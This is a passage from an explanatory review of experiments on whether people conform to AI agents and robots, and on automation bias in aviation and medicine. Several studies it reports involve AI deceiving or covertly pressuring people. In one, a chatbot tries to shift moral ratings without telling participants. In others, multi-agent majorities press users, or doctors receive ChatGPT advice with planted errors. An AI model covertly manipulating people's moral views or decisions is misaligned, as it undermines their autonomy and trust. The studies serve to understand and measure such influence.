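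Riva and colleagues compared the influence of an AI with that of another person. In their first study, 156 people had seven seconds to estimate how many dots were in an image containing between 138 and 288. They then saw two estimates, supposedly from an AI and another person, before giving their own. One estimate was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low, so neither source was more accurate. Participants' answers were closer to the AI's estimate, by a small but statistically significant margin (0.2 standard deviations). When asked which source was more accurate, 121 chose the AI and 21 chose the person.

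The influence seems to have lasted after the AI's estimates disappeared. In a final round without them, people guessed 35 dots higher than at the start if the AI had overestimated, and 16 higher if it had underestimated. This fits informational influence, because someone who has accepted another source's estimate has no reason to drop it when that source is gone.

In the second study, 102 people looked at Dixit pictures with two descriptive words, one supposedly chosen by an AI and the other by a person. They marked on an 11-point scale which word fitted better. This time they leaned towards the person's word, but on average by only about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale. They hadn't rated the pictures beforehand, so the study measured which source they preferred rather than whether either source changed their minds.

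This seems to conflict with the card game, where people did follow robots on what a picture meant. Riva and colleagues suggest that people notice a machine's supposed lack of emotional understanding more when there is a human alternative. Both studies also predate ChatGPT. Participants described AI as a fast calculator that lacked feeling, but people who now use chatbots to interpret pictures and poems may see it differently. If perceived expertise drives the effect, AI's influence on questions of meaning should grow as people come to see it as better at answering them.

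### A majority of openly labelled bots

People can go along with a majority even when they have been told that it consists of bots. *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports an experiment from summer 2022 in which 72 people, mostly students at Heidelberg University, answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their views on six statements about economic policy. They later saw the same items with the answers of three bots. The bots had nicknames and AI-generated faces, but the instructions clearly described them as bots. The bots' answers were scripted, not generated by a language model.

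Conformity averaged 63.4% on the factual questions and 22.9% on the policy statements. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared with each other or with Asch's conformity rate. The factual score is the share of possible switches to the bots' answer that people made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. The policy score is how far people moved towards the bots' position, as a fraction of the distance between them.

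No group repeated the quiz without bots, so some answers might have changed anyway. But random changes are unlikely to explain the factual result. Each question had five options, so someone changing answers at random would move away from the bots' choice more easily than land on it, which would push the score below zero. A drift towards moderate views can't easily explain the policy result either. Such a drift would look like conformity when the bots opposed the participant's view and like resistance when they took a more extreme version of it, but conformity did not differ significantly between these two conditions.

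Conformity on the factual questions looks largely informational. Participants earned money for correct answers, and those who had done worse on their own conformed more. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about history and geography, the main topics, conformed less. The economic policy questions had no correct answer to reward, so the study attributes the shift there mainly to the discomfort of being the only one to disagree. But people who had done badly on the factual questions also conformed more on policy, so some may have thought the bots were better informed there too.

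When participants later described the other players, 90% did not call them bots. Some may have forgotten the label, while others may not have thought it worth mentioning. The bots clearly influenced participants despite the label. The label may have reduced that influence, but we can't tell because the experiment had no comparison group that saw unlabelled bots.

### Does it matter how many chatbots disagree with you?

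Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether several chatbots have more influence than one. About 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Scripts supplied the agents' main arguments, and GPT-4 generated short replies to what participants wrote. Every group heard the same arguments, either all from one agent or from several agents taking turns. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

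When agents disagreed with people, those who talked to three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale. Those who talked to one agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. In separate analyses of each topic, the number of agents made a significant difference for video games but not for self-driving cars.

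People reported more normative influence from five agents than from one. For example, they agreed more strongly that they had felt they had to go along with the agents. They did not report significantly more informational influence. In written answers, one person in the single-agent group mentioned pressure to agree, as did four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Song and colleagues suggest that people see several AI agents as the same system repeating itself, which makes their agreement uncomfortable but not more convincing.

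This is some of the best evidence that a group of machines can make people feel left out. It is weaker evidence that this feeling changed their opinions, because people reported the most pressure from five agents but changed their minds most with three. Song and colleagues attribute the mismatch to reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The participants who faced five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and the younger people among them reported more pressure. On one topic, age could account for about a third of the difference in reported pressure between five agents and one.

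The host of the discussion may also have contributed. Two participants said they felt like outsiders when the host pointed out that the other agents all agreed. A version without this announcement would show whether the number of agents alone was enough to make participants feel like outsiders.

### One dissenting AI

A single truthful partner made Asch's participants far less likely to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides evidence on whether a dissenting AI has a similar effect. In its experiments, 348 people in Japan each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

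Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by features such as age or education, and each was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned the features behind each prediction into a short written explanation. Participants therefore read fluent advice written by a language model, although the decision trees had made the predictions.

People's final answers were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on the income task (about 74% against 71%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not significantly so on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Agreement within the panel made people more likely to follow the majority, but a larger panel did not consistently do so. The table shows how often people in the five-AI groups switched to the majority's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

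| Prediction | All five AIs agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

When a single AI dissented, participants switched their answers significantly less often on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the drop on the income task was not significant. In the three-AI groups, participants who were right at first kept their answer only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, when all three AIs were wrong. They kept it 60% to 75% of the time when one of the three dissented from a wrong majority.

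These results don't establish that the dissenter caused the difference, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign disagreement at random. It arose when the decision trees split, which probably happened more often in difficult cases. To isolate the dissenter's effect, researchers could show everyone the same case and add a dissenting adviser for half of them.

Even if the dissenter did cause the drop, it need not reflect less social pressure, because someone who was only counting votes would also switch less often as disagreement grew. Suppose five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If all five agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. With one dissenter, the odds fall to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, because the dissenter cancels out one of the others. With a three-to-two split, they are only 7 to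 3.

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people were both counting votes and responding to social influence. Participants in the multi-AI groups sometimes wrote that they felt they "had to go along" with a majority. But average ratings of felt pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and did not rise significantly with the number of AIs. Across the nine combinations of task and panel size, switching correlated significantly with felt pressure in one and with thinking the AI was more intelligent than oneself in two. About one of these 18 correlations would be significant by chance, so they only weakly support either kind of influence.

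In a second study, 88 people received advice from three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. On average, these human-like features did not change participants' accuracy, how often they followed the majority or how much pressure they reported. In the income task, however, those who felt more pressure from the human-like advisers switched more often. One participant complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy". The groups had only about 30 people per task, so the study may have missed a modest average effect.

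### Approval or evidence?

For adults, the evidence for informational influence is stronger. The most useful comparison is Vollmer and colleagues' line task, where people have little reason to follow the group except to fit in, and adults conformed to people but not to robots. Where machines did influence adults' answers, the question was usually hard and the machines could plausibly have known the answer. *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions* (2026) reports that people conform more to a group that answers quickly, but that speed has less effect when the group is made up of robots, because people infer less confidence from a robot's quick reply.

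The main exceptions involve children and matters of opinion. The children may have wanted to fit in with the robots, but they could also have trusted the robots' judgement. On matters of opinion, people reported pressure from a group of chatbots and shifted their views towards those of the bots, which had no special knowledge of economic policy. Studies of small robots that recite line numbers may also be a poor guide to how people respond to chatbots that argue back and remember who disagreed with them.

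A version of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment could separate normative from informational influence more directly. Participants would answer the same questions after the same group of chatbots, but only half would believe that the chatbots could see their answers. If people conformed less when their answers were hidden, the influence would be at least partly normative. If hiding the answers made no difference, the influence would probably be informational. The experiment would also have to hide individual answers from the researchers in both conditions, since people may care more about looking foolish to a researcher than to a machine.

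People who follow machines for information can still trust a majority too much. Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so they could easily share mistakes, yet participants became more confident when all the trees agreed. Chatbots that run on one underlying model pose the same problem. To test whether people count one opinion five times, researchers could tell some participants that all five advisers are copies of one system and see whether unanimous agreement still makes them more confident.

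## Does an AI change what people think is right, or only what they say?

People can go along with an AI without changing their minds. If they have internalised a moral view from it, they should hold that view in private, apply it to cases the AI never mentioned, and keep it after the AI is gone. Suppose a nurse agrees with a chatbot that it is wrong to lie to patients to spare their feelings. If she has really accepted this, she will say so on an anonymous form, object when a lawyer tells a client a similar lie, and still think so next month.

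None of the experiments below ran all of these tests on the same people. In the best one, discussions with a chatbot shifted moral judgements for at least two weeks. Most of the others measured people's views within minutes, so they can't show whether a change lasted.

### Spoken and written answers

Researchers can check for private agreement by having people answer aloud and then in writing. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, did this with 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone to establish the usual answers. For 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers then scripted answers that contradicted these.

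One group heard the scripted answers from six confederates on a video call. A second group heard them from an AI voice, and a third from an AI voice that added a sentence or two of reasoning, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The "AI" was a Wizard-of-Oz setup in which a hidden assistant played recordings of a synthetic voice. This let the researchers control exactly what participants heard, but it prevented participants from questioning the AI or arguing with it.

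On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The AI without reasons had significantly less influence than either of the others. The difference between the human group and the AI with reasons was not significant, but this doesn't show that they were equally influential. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.1 points more conformity with the AI to 0.3 points more with the humans.

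The index is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the average distance from the control group's answers, but they wrote the script to contradict those answers. On that description, a low score would mean people had resisted the script. The scores make sense as a measure of conformity only if they show the distance from the scripted answers. The main comparison also leaves out the control group, so it ranks the three sources without showing how far any of them moved people from what they would have said alone.

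The difference between spoken and written answers is clearer. With the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, against 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. Many people apparently agreed with the group aloud and then wrote down what they really thought. One participant who heard the AI that gave no reasons explained why it put less pressure on people: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

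The figure for the AI without reasons may be low only because few people followed it, so few had anything to take back. The figure for the AI with reasons is more informative because people do seem to have followed it, yet they rarely wrote down something different afterwards. This suggests that they weren't just being polite to a machine. But they filled in the form straight after speaking, so they may have just repeated themselves, and they knew that researchers would read it. Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasoning may change attitudes beyond the interaction, but they did not ask participants again later or test them on new kinds of cases.

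### Three opponents or one dissenter

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that a majority produces compliance, in which people give in publicly but keep their private opinion. He thought a minority that sticks to its position instead makes people re-examine the question, which can lead to conversion, a slower but deeper change of mind. Compliance here has roughly Kelman's narrow meaning, and conversion is close to internalisation.

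*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested whether AI agents have these effects. In the experiment, 127 people in Britain and the United States each discussed two statements with three agents running on GPT-4o. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other was about values or preference, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants recorded their position (from −50 to +50) and their confidence (from 0 to 100) before the discussion and after each of its four rounds.

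For 41 people, all three agents argued against the person's position throughout. For 43, one agent opposed them while the other two agreed with them. For the remaining 43, one agent also opposed them at first, but the other two switched sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On the factual statements, the unanimous majority moved people furthest from where they had started, but not always towards the agents. Ten of the 41 people moved consistently towards the agents' position, seven moved consistently away from it, and the rest went back and forth. On the value statements, the three arrangements had similar effects, and only 9% to 12% of people in each group ever changed sides.

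Moscovici's theory predicts that a majority produces compliance and a lone dissenter produces conversion, but the evidence for this difference is slight. On the factual statements, 14 of 43 people moved consistently towards the dissenter and 10 moved consistently towards the majority. Participants also rated how far they had answered against their beliefs because of pressure (compliance) and how far their beliefs had changed (conversion). Neither rating differed significantly between the arrangements. In every arrangement, people reported more conversion than compliance, but they may have been reluctant to admit giving in to a chatbot.

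Spreading dissent seems to have persuaded some participants and led others only to say they agreed. One participant felt they "must have missed something" when other agents joined the dissenter, while another wrote, "I aligned publicly but wasn't fully convinced." Lee and Lee did not follow participants up, so we don't know whether the changes that felt like conversion lasted longer than the others.

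### Watching another AI change its mind

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI agent, running on GPT-4.1, that encouraged healthier eating. For three quarters of them, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener and was sceptical at first. Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns for some people and stayed unconvinced for others. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

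Among people who had chatted with Yuu first, attitudes shifted 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu was persuaded than when it wasn't. Compared with people who talked to the persuading agent alone, attitudes shifted 0.36 points less with the unconvinced Yuu and 0.27 points more with the persuaded Yuu, though the 0.27-point difference was not significant. Without the friendly chat, a persuaded Yuu shifted attitudes no more than having no Yuu. The evidence that a doubting AI companion weakens persuasion is therefore better than the evidence that an agreeing one strengthens it.

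The experiment can also overstate attitude change, because it compares how people said they ate before the conversation with how they said they would like to eat afterwards. Someone who had wanted to eat better all along would count as having changed. This affects every group, so comparisons between groups are still informative, but the experiment measured stated intentions only minutes after the conversation. A food diary a month later would show whether people had adopted the advice.

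### What a robot's reply implies

A machine can also affect moral judgements without arguing for anything. Many robots that take spoken instructions ask for clarification of an ambiguous instruction before they check whether the act is permissible. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, suspected that asking for clarification makes a bad request seem more acceptable.

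Fifty-eight people watched videos of a Pepper robot in a laboratory. In one version, a person told the robot to knock over "the computer", and it asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. In the other, the person told it to inspect the computer, and it asked which one to inspect. Before and after this exchange, viewers rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7. The average rating was about 2 beforehand, and it rose by about one standard deviation more after the "knock over" version than after the "inspect" version.

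The person's request could have caused this change, because it also differed between the versions. Jackson and Williams (2020) kept the request the same in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*. All 80 viewers saw a person ask Pepper to steal a cash box. Some then saw the robot ask which of two boxes to steal, while others saw it refuse and say that stealing was forbidden. Viewers who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible, so the robot's reply affected their ratings. But nobody gave a rating before watching, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm, the question may have weakened it, or both.

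These viewers were filling in an online survey about a video and had little reason to please the robot, so their answers were probably sincere. But the answers may have reflected how they read the situation rather than what they thought was right. Someone who hears a robot calmly ask which computer to knock over may infer that the computers are already broken, and still think it wrong to damage working equipment. Asking viewers about property damage in a different setting would show whether their norm had changed. Jackson and Williams also leave open whether the effect lasts after people leave the room.

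### Moral judgements two weeks later

Two studies from 2026 tested people again after a delay. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, and the other from which choice would produce the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged them all alone again.

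The researchers wanted to measure concern for rules and concern for outcomes separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two concerns conflict. In the other ten, the act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both concerns count against it. If A is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the concerns agree, and C is the share they reject when the concerns conflict, the standard formulas are:

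outcome score = A − C

rule score = C / (1 − outcome score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts where the concerns agree and five of the ten where they conflict has an outcome score of 0.4 and a rule score of about 0.83. If a chatbot persuades her to accept two more of the acts that do more good than harm, her outcome score rises to 0.6, while her rule score falls only to 0.75.

Each chatbot moved people in its own direction. Straight after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than those who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot, who scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on outcomes. Two weeks later, these gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained.

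This experiment had no group without a chatbot, but practice or a general drift in opinion can't easily explain why the answers of two randomly assigned groups diverged. The divergence is good evidence that the change outlasted the conversation. People also gave their final answers alone, so they were under no direct pressure to agree with a chatbot, although they knew that the researchers would see their answers. The main weakness is that the dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may have remembered the verdict they reached with the chatbot without accepting the principle behind it.

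The second experiment tested whether the change carried over to new questions. After going through the dilemmas with a chatbot or alone, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's concern for rules, and a statistical model linked this to less willingness to vote for all 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who agree outcomes matter can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be.

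The policies that lost support included abortion freedom, the death penalty and restrictions on owning firearms, which don't fit neatly with a single set of moral rules. Lyu and colleagues explain this as reluctance to endorse any new policy that might violate a moral value. If so, people may have carried over caution about change more than a principle. The researchers randomly assigned only the chatbot, not people's concern for rules, so the model can't establish that this concern caused the lower support. People rated the policies in the same study session, so we don't know whether the effect on their political views lasted.

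*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter conversations. In a laboratory in Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. They talked to a chatbot for five minutes before rating each act again. For four acts, the chatbot tried to change their rating without telling them. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four acts, it chatted about neutral topics like cats and dogs. The conversations were in Chinese, which the experimenter could not understand, so participants had less reason to worry about the experimenter's opinion of them.

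| What the chatbot did | Immorality rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Discussed a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These figures overstate the chatbot's lasting influence. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Ratings of comparable acts from the neutral chats did not drift significantly straight after the conversations, so the immediate effect seems real. Two weeks later, however, people also found the comparable acts they had first rated above 5 significantly more acceptable. The ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed stable over the same two weeks, which Teng and colleagues treat as evidence of lasting persuasion. But if the neutral ratings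 fell during that time, the gap between the two narrowed. Part of the effect may have lasted, but there is little support for the claim that it grew stronger.

The chatbot also had only a small overall effect on how severely participants thought each wrongdoer deserved to be punished, and this effect had disappeared two weeks later. Someone who has truly come to see an act as less wrong would often want a milder punishment for it. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot targeted only judgements of immorality and that punishment is a separate judgement. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the change in moral views still looks narrow.

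Neither study can show that an AI changes moral views more deeply than a person would, because no participants discussed the cases with another person. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after a language model argued against it, but again, no group received counterarguments from a person.

A stronger experiment would have people discuss moral cases with either a chatbot or a person who used the same arguments. A month later, an apparently unrelated research team would ask them about new cases and give them a chance to act on their answers. If both groups still differed from people who had not had a discussion, it would be much harder to explain the change as memory or a wish to please the researchers.

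### When an AI reports what other people think

An AI can also change what people do without changing what they think is right. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can water his lawn during a dry spell, and it tells him that most people in his town disapprove. He still sees nothing wrong with watering, but he decides not to because he doesn't want his neighbours to think badly of him. The chatbot has changed his belief about what others approve of, which is one kind of normative belief.

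He is acting on what the neighbours think, not deferring to the chatbot. He only has to believe that the chatbot is well informed, and he would have done the same if he had read the figure in the local newspaper. A chatbot can therefore affect his behaviour even if it has no authority and its approval means nothing to him.

In the coins experiment, people were much more willing to follow ChatGPT's rule when they imagined that almost everybody disapproved of breaking it. This suggests that an AI's report of widespread disapproval could make many people comply if they believed it. The experiment doesn't show whether they would believe it, because the researchers asked them only to imagine those levels of disapproval.

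This kind of influence is easy to mistake for internalisation. The man may leave his lawn dry for weeks after closing the chatbot, and stop washing his car too, because he still thinks the neighbours disapprove. His behaviour has lasted and carried over to a new case, but he hasn't accepted the norm. Correcting the report would reveal the difference. If he learns that most of his neighbours don't mind, he should start watering again, whereas someone who had come to think watering was wrong would not.

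A report about others can still lead to internalisation. The man might think that so many people wouldn't object without a good reason, look up how low the reservoir is, and decide that they are right. He would then have his own reason, which would still hold if he learned that the chatbot had exaggerated.

A false report can also become true. If the chatbot tells everyone in town that most people disapprove of watering, many may stop. They then see dry lawns along the street and conclude that the chatbot was right, even if hardly anyone objected at the start. Their beliefs about what others do now support the norm as well, and newcomers may adopt it without ever using the chatbot.

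Researchers could separate the influence of public opinion from that of the AI by telling one group that an AI found 80% of people disapprove of something, and a second group that a polling organisation found the same. They would tell a third group only that the AI itself disapproves. If the first two groups changed their behaviour equally and the third didn't, people would be responding to what they believed about the public. If the third group changed too, people would be giving weight to the AI's judgement as well.

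## When do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

The man who asks a chatbot about his neighbours treats its answer as information. People use a lot of automated advice this way, which usually serves them well because most of the advice is right. But in experiments with flight simulators, mammograms and written medical cases, people often accepted wrong advice even though they had the means to reject it. Experience and training reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. People also make mistakes when they ignore good advice, so following machines less often would not solve the problem by itself.

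### Errors of omission and commission

Research on automation bias grew out of aviation, where the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people use automated cockpit aids. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid failed to report it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive from the aid, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Only commission errors are strictly compliance with a directive, but an aid's silence can have a similar effect, because people who rely on its prompts take silence to mean that nothing needs doing.

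*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the map and gauges were always right.

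Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students responded correctly to 88.67 events on average with it and 83.68 without it. Its correct prompts led them to get about 11 more events right, while its failures to prompt and wrong directives led them to get about six more wrong. Following the aid blindly would have given them almost the same score, since it handled 88 of the 100 events correctly.

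On average, these students guessed that 82% of the aid's directives were right, when the true figure was 94%, so people can evidently follow a machine's mistakes even while underestimating its accuracy. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain their mistakes.

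### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both errors mainly through attention. People doing several tasks at once give less attention to the one a machine is handling. If the machine gets it right, nothing bad happens, and giving it less attention comes to seem safe. People rarely have a reason to change this habit when the machine is reliable, so they can be poorly prepared when it fails.

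This explains omission errors well. Commission errors are harder to explain, because some people look at the right gauge and still follow the wrong directive. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that inattention can cause these errors too, since people can look at information without properly taking it in. On this account, people can make a commission error without having weighed the evidence and sided with the machine.

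Skitka's experiment fits the attention account only partly. The joystick task ran continuously and kept the students busy. But students with the aid did not follow the target significantly more accurately than students without it, as they should have if the aid had freed their attention for that task. They also found the experiment just as difficult. They may not have used the freed attention for anything in particular, or they may have been handing over responsibility more than managing a heavy workload. Varying the difficulty of the joystick task would help to separate these explanations, because only the attention account clearly predicts more errors when the task gets harder.

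### Following a robot that had already gone the wrong way

People have little time to check advice in an emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and an alarm went off. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

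*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. According to R&D World, there were 42 volunteers including those in smaller follow-up tests, of whom 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit.

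The robot's earlier mistakes may still have affected trust. Everyone followed it, which creates a ceiling effect like the one in the shock experiment with the professor and the robot. Only 13 people were in the group that had seen it fail, so the true rate of following could be as low as about 75%.

It is also debatable whether people in the main experiment were wrong to follow the robot, because it pointed to an exit and led them away from a hallway full of smoke. The follow-up tests provide clearer evidence of overreliance, because some people followed the robot's directions even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. According to the researchers, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

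The researchers suggest that people may have followed the robot because it had become an "authority figure", which would make this at least partly obedience. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers raised. Participants may have guessed that there was no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. A comparison with an illuminated arrow pointing the same way would help test some of these explanations. If people followed the arrow just as often, the result could be explained without the robot's authority or politeness towards it.

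### How to measure overreliance

Counting how often people follow a machine says little about how well they use it. A better approach is to have people answer alone first, show them the advice, and let them change their answer. Researchers can then calculate two rates from the cases where the advice differs from the first answer:

overreliance rate = wrong advice adopted / all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

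underreliance rate = right advice rejected / all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

Suppose a loan officer makes 100 predictions about whether borrowers will repay. There are only two possible answers each time. Alone, she would be right in 65 cases. A program that advises her is right in 70, and its errors are independent of hers. On average, both are right in 45.5 cases and both are wrong in 10.5. In 24.5 cases only the program is right, and in 19.5 only she is. They therefore disagree in 44 cases, and her final score depends on what she does in these:

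final score = 65 + 24.5a − 19.5b

When she and the program disagree, *a* is the rate at which she switches to its answer if it is right, and *b* is the rate at which she switches if it is wrong. So *b* is her overreliance rate, and 1 − *a* is her underreliance rate.

| What the loan officer does | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 100% | 0% | 65 |
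| Switches in 30% of all disagreements | 70% | 30% | 66.5 |
| Switches in 80% of all disagreements | 20% | 80% | 69 |
| Always switches | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Switches in 80% when the program is right and 30% when it is wrong | 20% | 30% | About 79 |

In the first four rows she is equally likely to switch whether the program is right or wrong, and her score stays between 65 and 70 however much she trusts it. She does much better in the last row because she can often tell good advice from bad. The harm in the third row occurs because she doesn't tell them apart, and trusting the program less would not fix that. If a warning made her switch in 30% of disagreements instead of 80%, her overreliance would fall sharply, but she would get 2.5 more predictions wrong.

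She can tell that the advice is wrong only if she has some clue, such as a document in the file that contradicts it. She also gains less from choosing between her own judgment and the program's if they tend to misjudge the same borrowers. The two will then disagree less often, and choosing between them can't correct the mistakes they share.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical experiments show that expertise helps people reject wrong advice, but only to a degree. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8%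 when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These gaps include the help from good suggestions as well as the harm from bad ones, so they overstate the harm. To measure the harm alone, researchers need to know how well people do without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

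Radiologists in the mammogram study saw only a category, but a chatbot can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such errors with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

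Assessors scored each answer without knowing which group the doctor was in. According to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, their final choice and sensible next steps. Doctors who received flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. They chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

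The two average scores differ by 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report a difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Their figure is an adjusted difference, a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would be if they were alike in other respects that affect scores. If one group had stronger doctors, for instance, the plain difference would partly reflect their ability, and the adjustment is meant to remove this effect. Here the two figures support much the same conclusion, since 11.6 lies well inside the interval.

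Both figures probably understate the effect of a planted error, because they average over all six cases and only three contained one. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the drop in the flawed cases was twice as large, about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. If the cases were also equally hard, doctors still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, so although the errors misled many of them, they did not accept everything ChatGPT wrote.

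### Is it the machine or the mistake?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague may also mislead a doctor. On this view, the trial unsurprisingly shows that bad advice makes diagnosis worse, but it doesn't show that it mattered that the advice was automated.

The objection is right about what the trial can prove, because both groups received recommendations from ChatGPT and only the planted errors differed. A third group would settle the matter if it received identical flawed recommendations but believed that an experienced doctor had written them. If these doctors did as well as those who received the flawed advice from ChatGPT, believing that the advice came from an AI would add nothing to the effect of the errors. If they did better, doctors would be trusting the advice more because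 it came from an AI. A fourth group with no recommendations would show whether flawed advice leaves doctors worse off than working alone.

Doctors could show automation bias, as usually defined, even if they would have followed the same advice from a colleague. A doctor who overlooks a contrary test result because of ChatGPT's recommendation is still accepting automated output too readily. But if doctors trust confident advice from any source, training them to be wary of AI in particular would do little to correct this, and might simply shift their trust to equally fallible colleagues.

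The objection applies less to Skitka's omission errors, because the aid gave no wrong information about the events that students missed. Just having the aid made them overlook gauges that students without one noticed. But a human assistant might have had the same effect, since people also relax when someone else is keeping watch.

### Training, accountability and traffic lights

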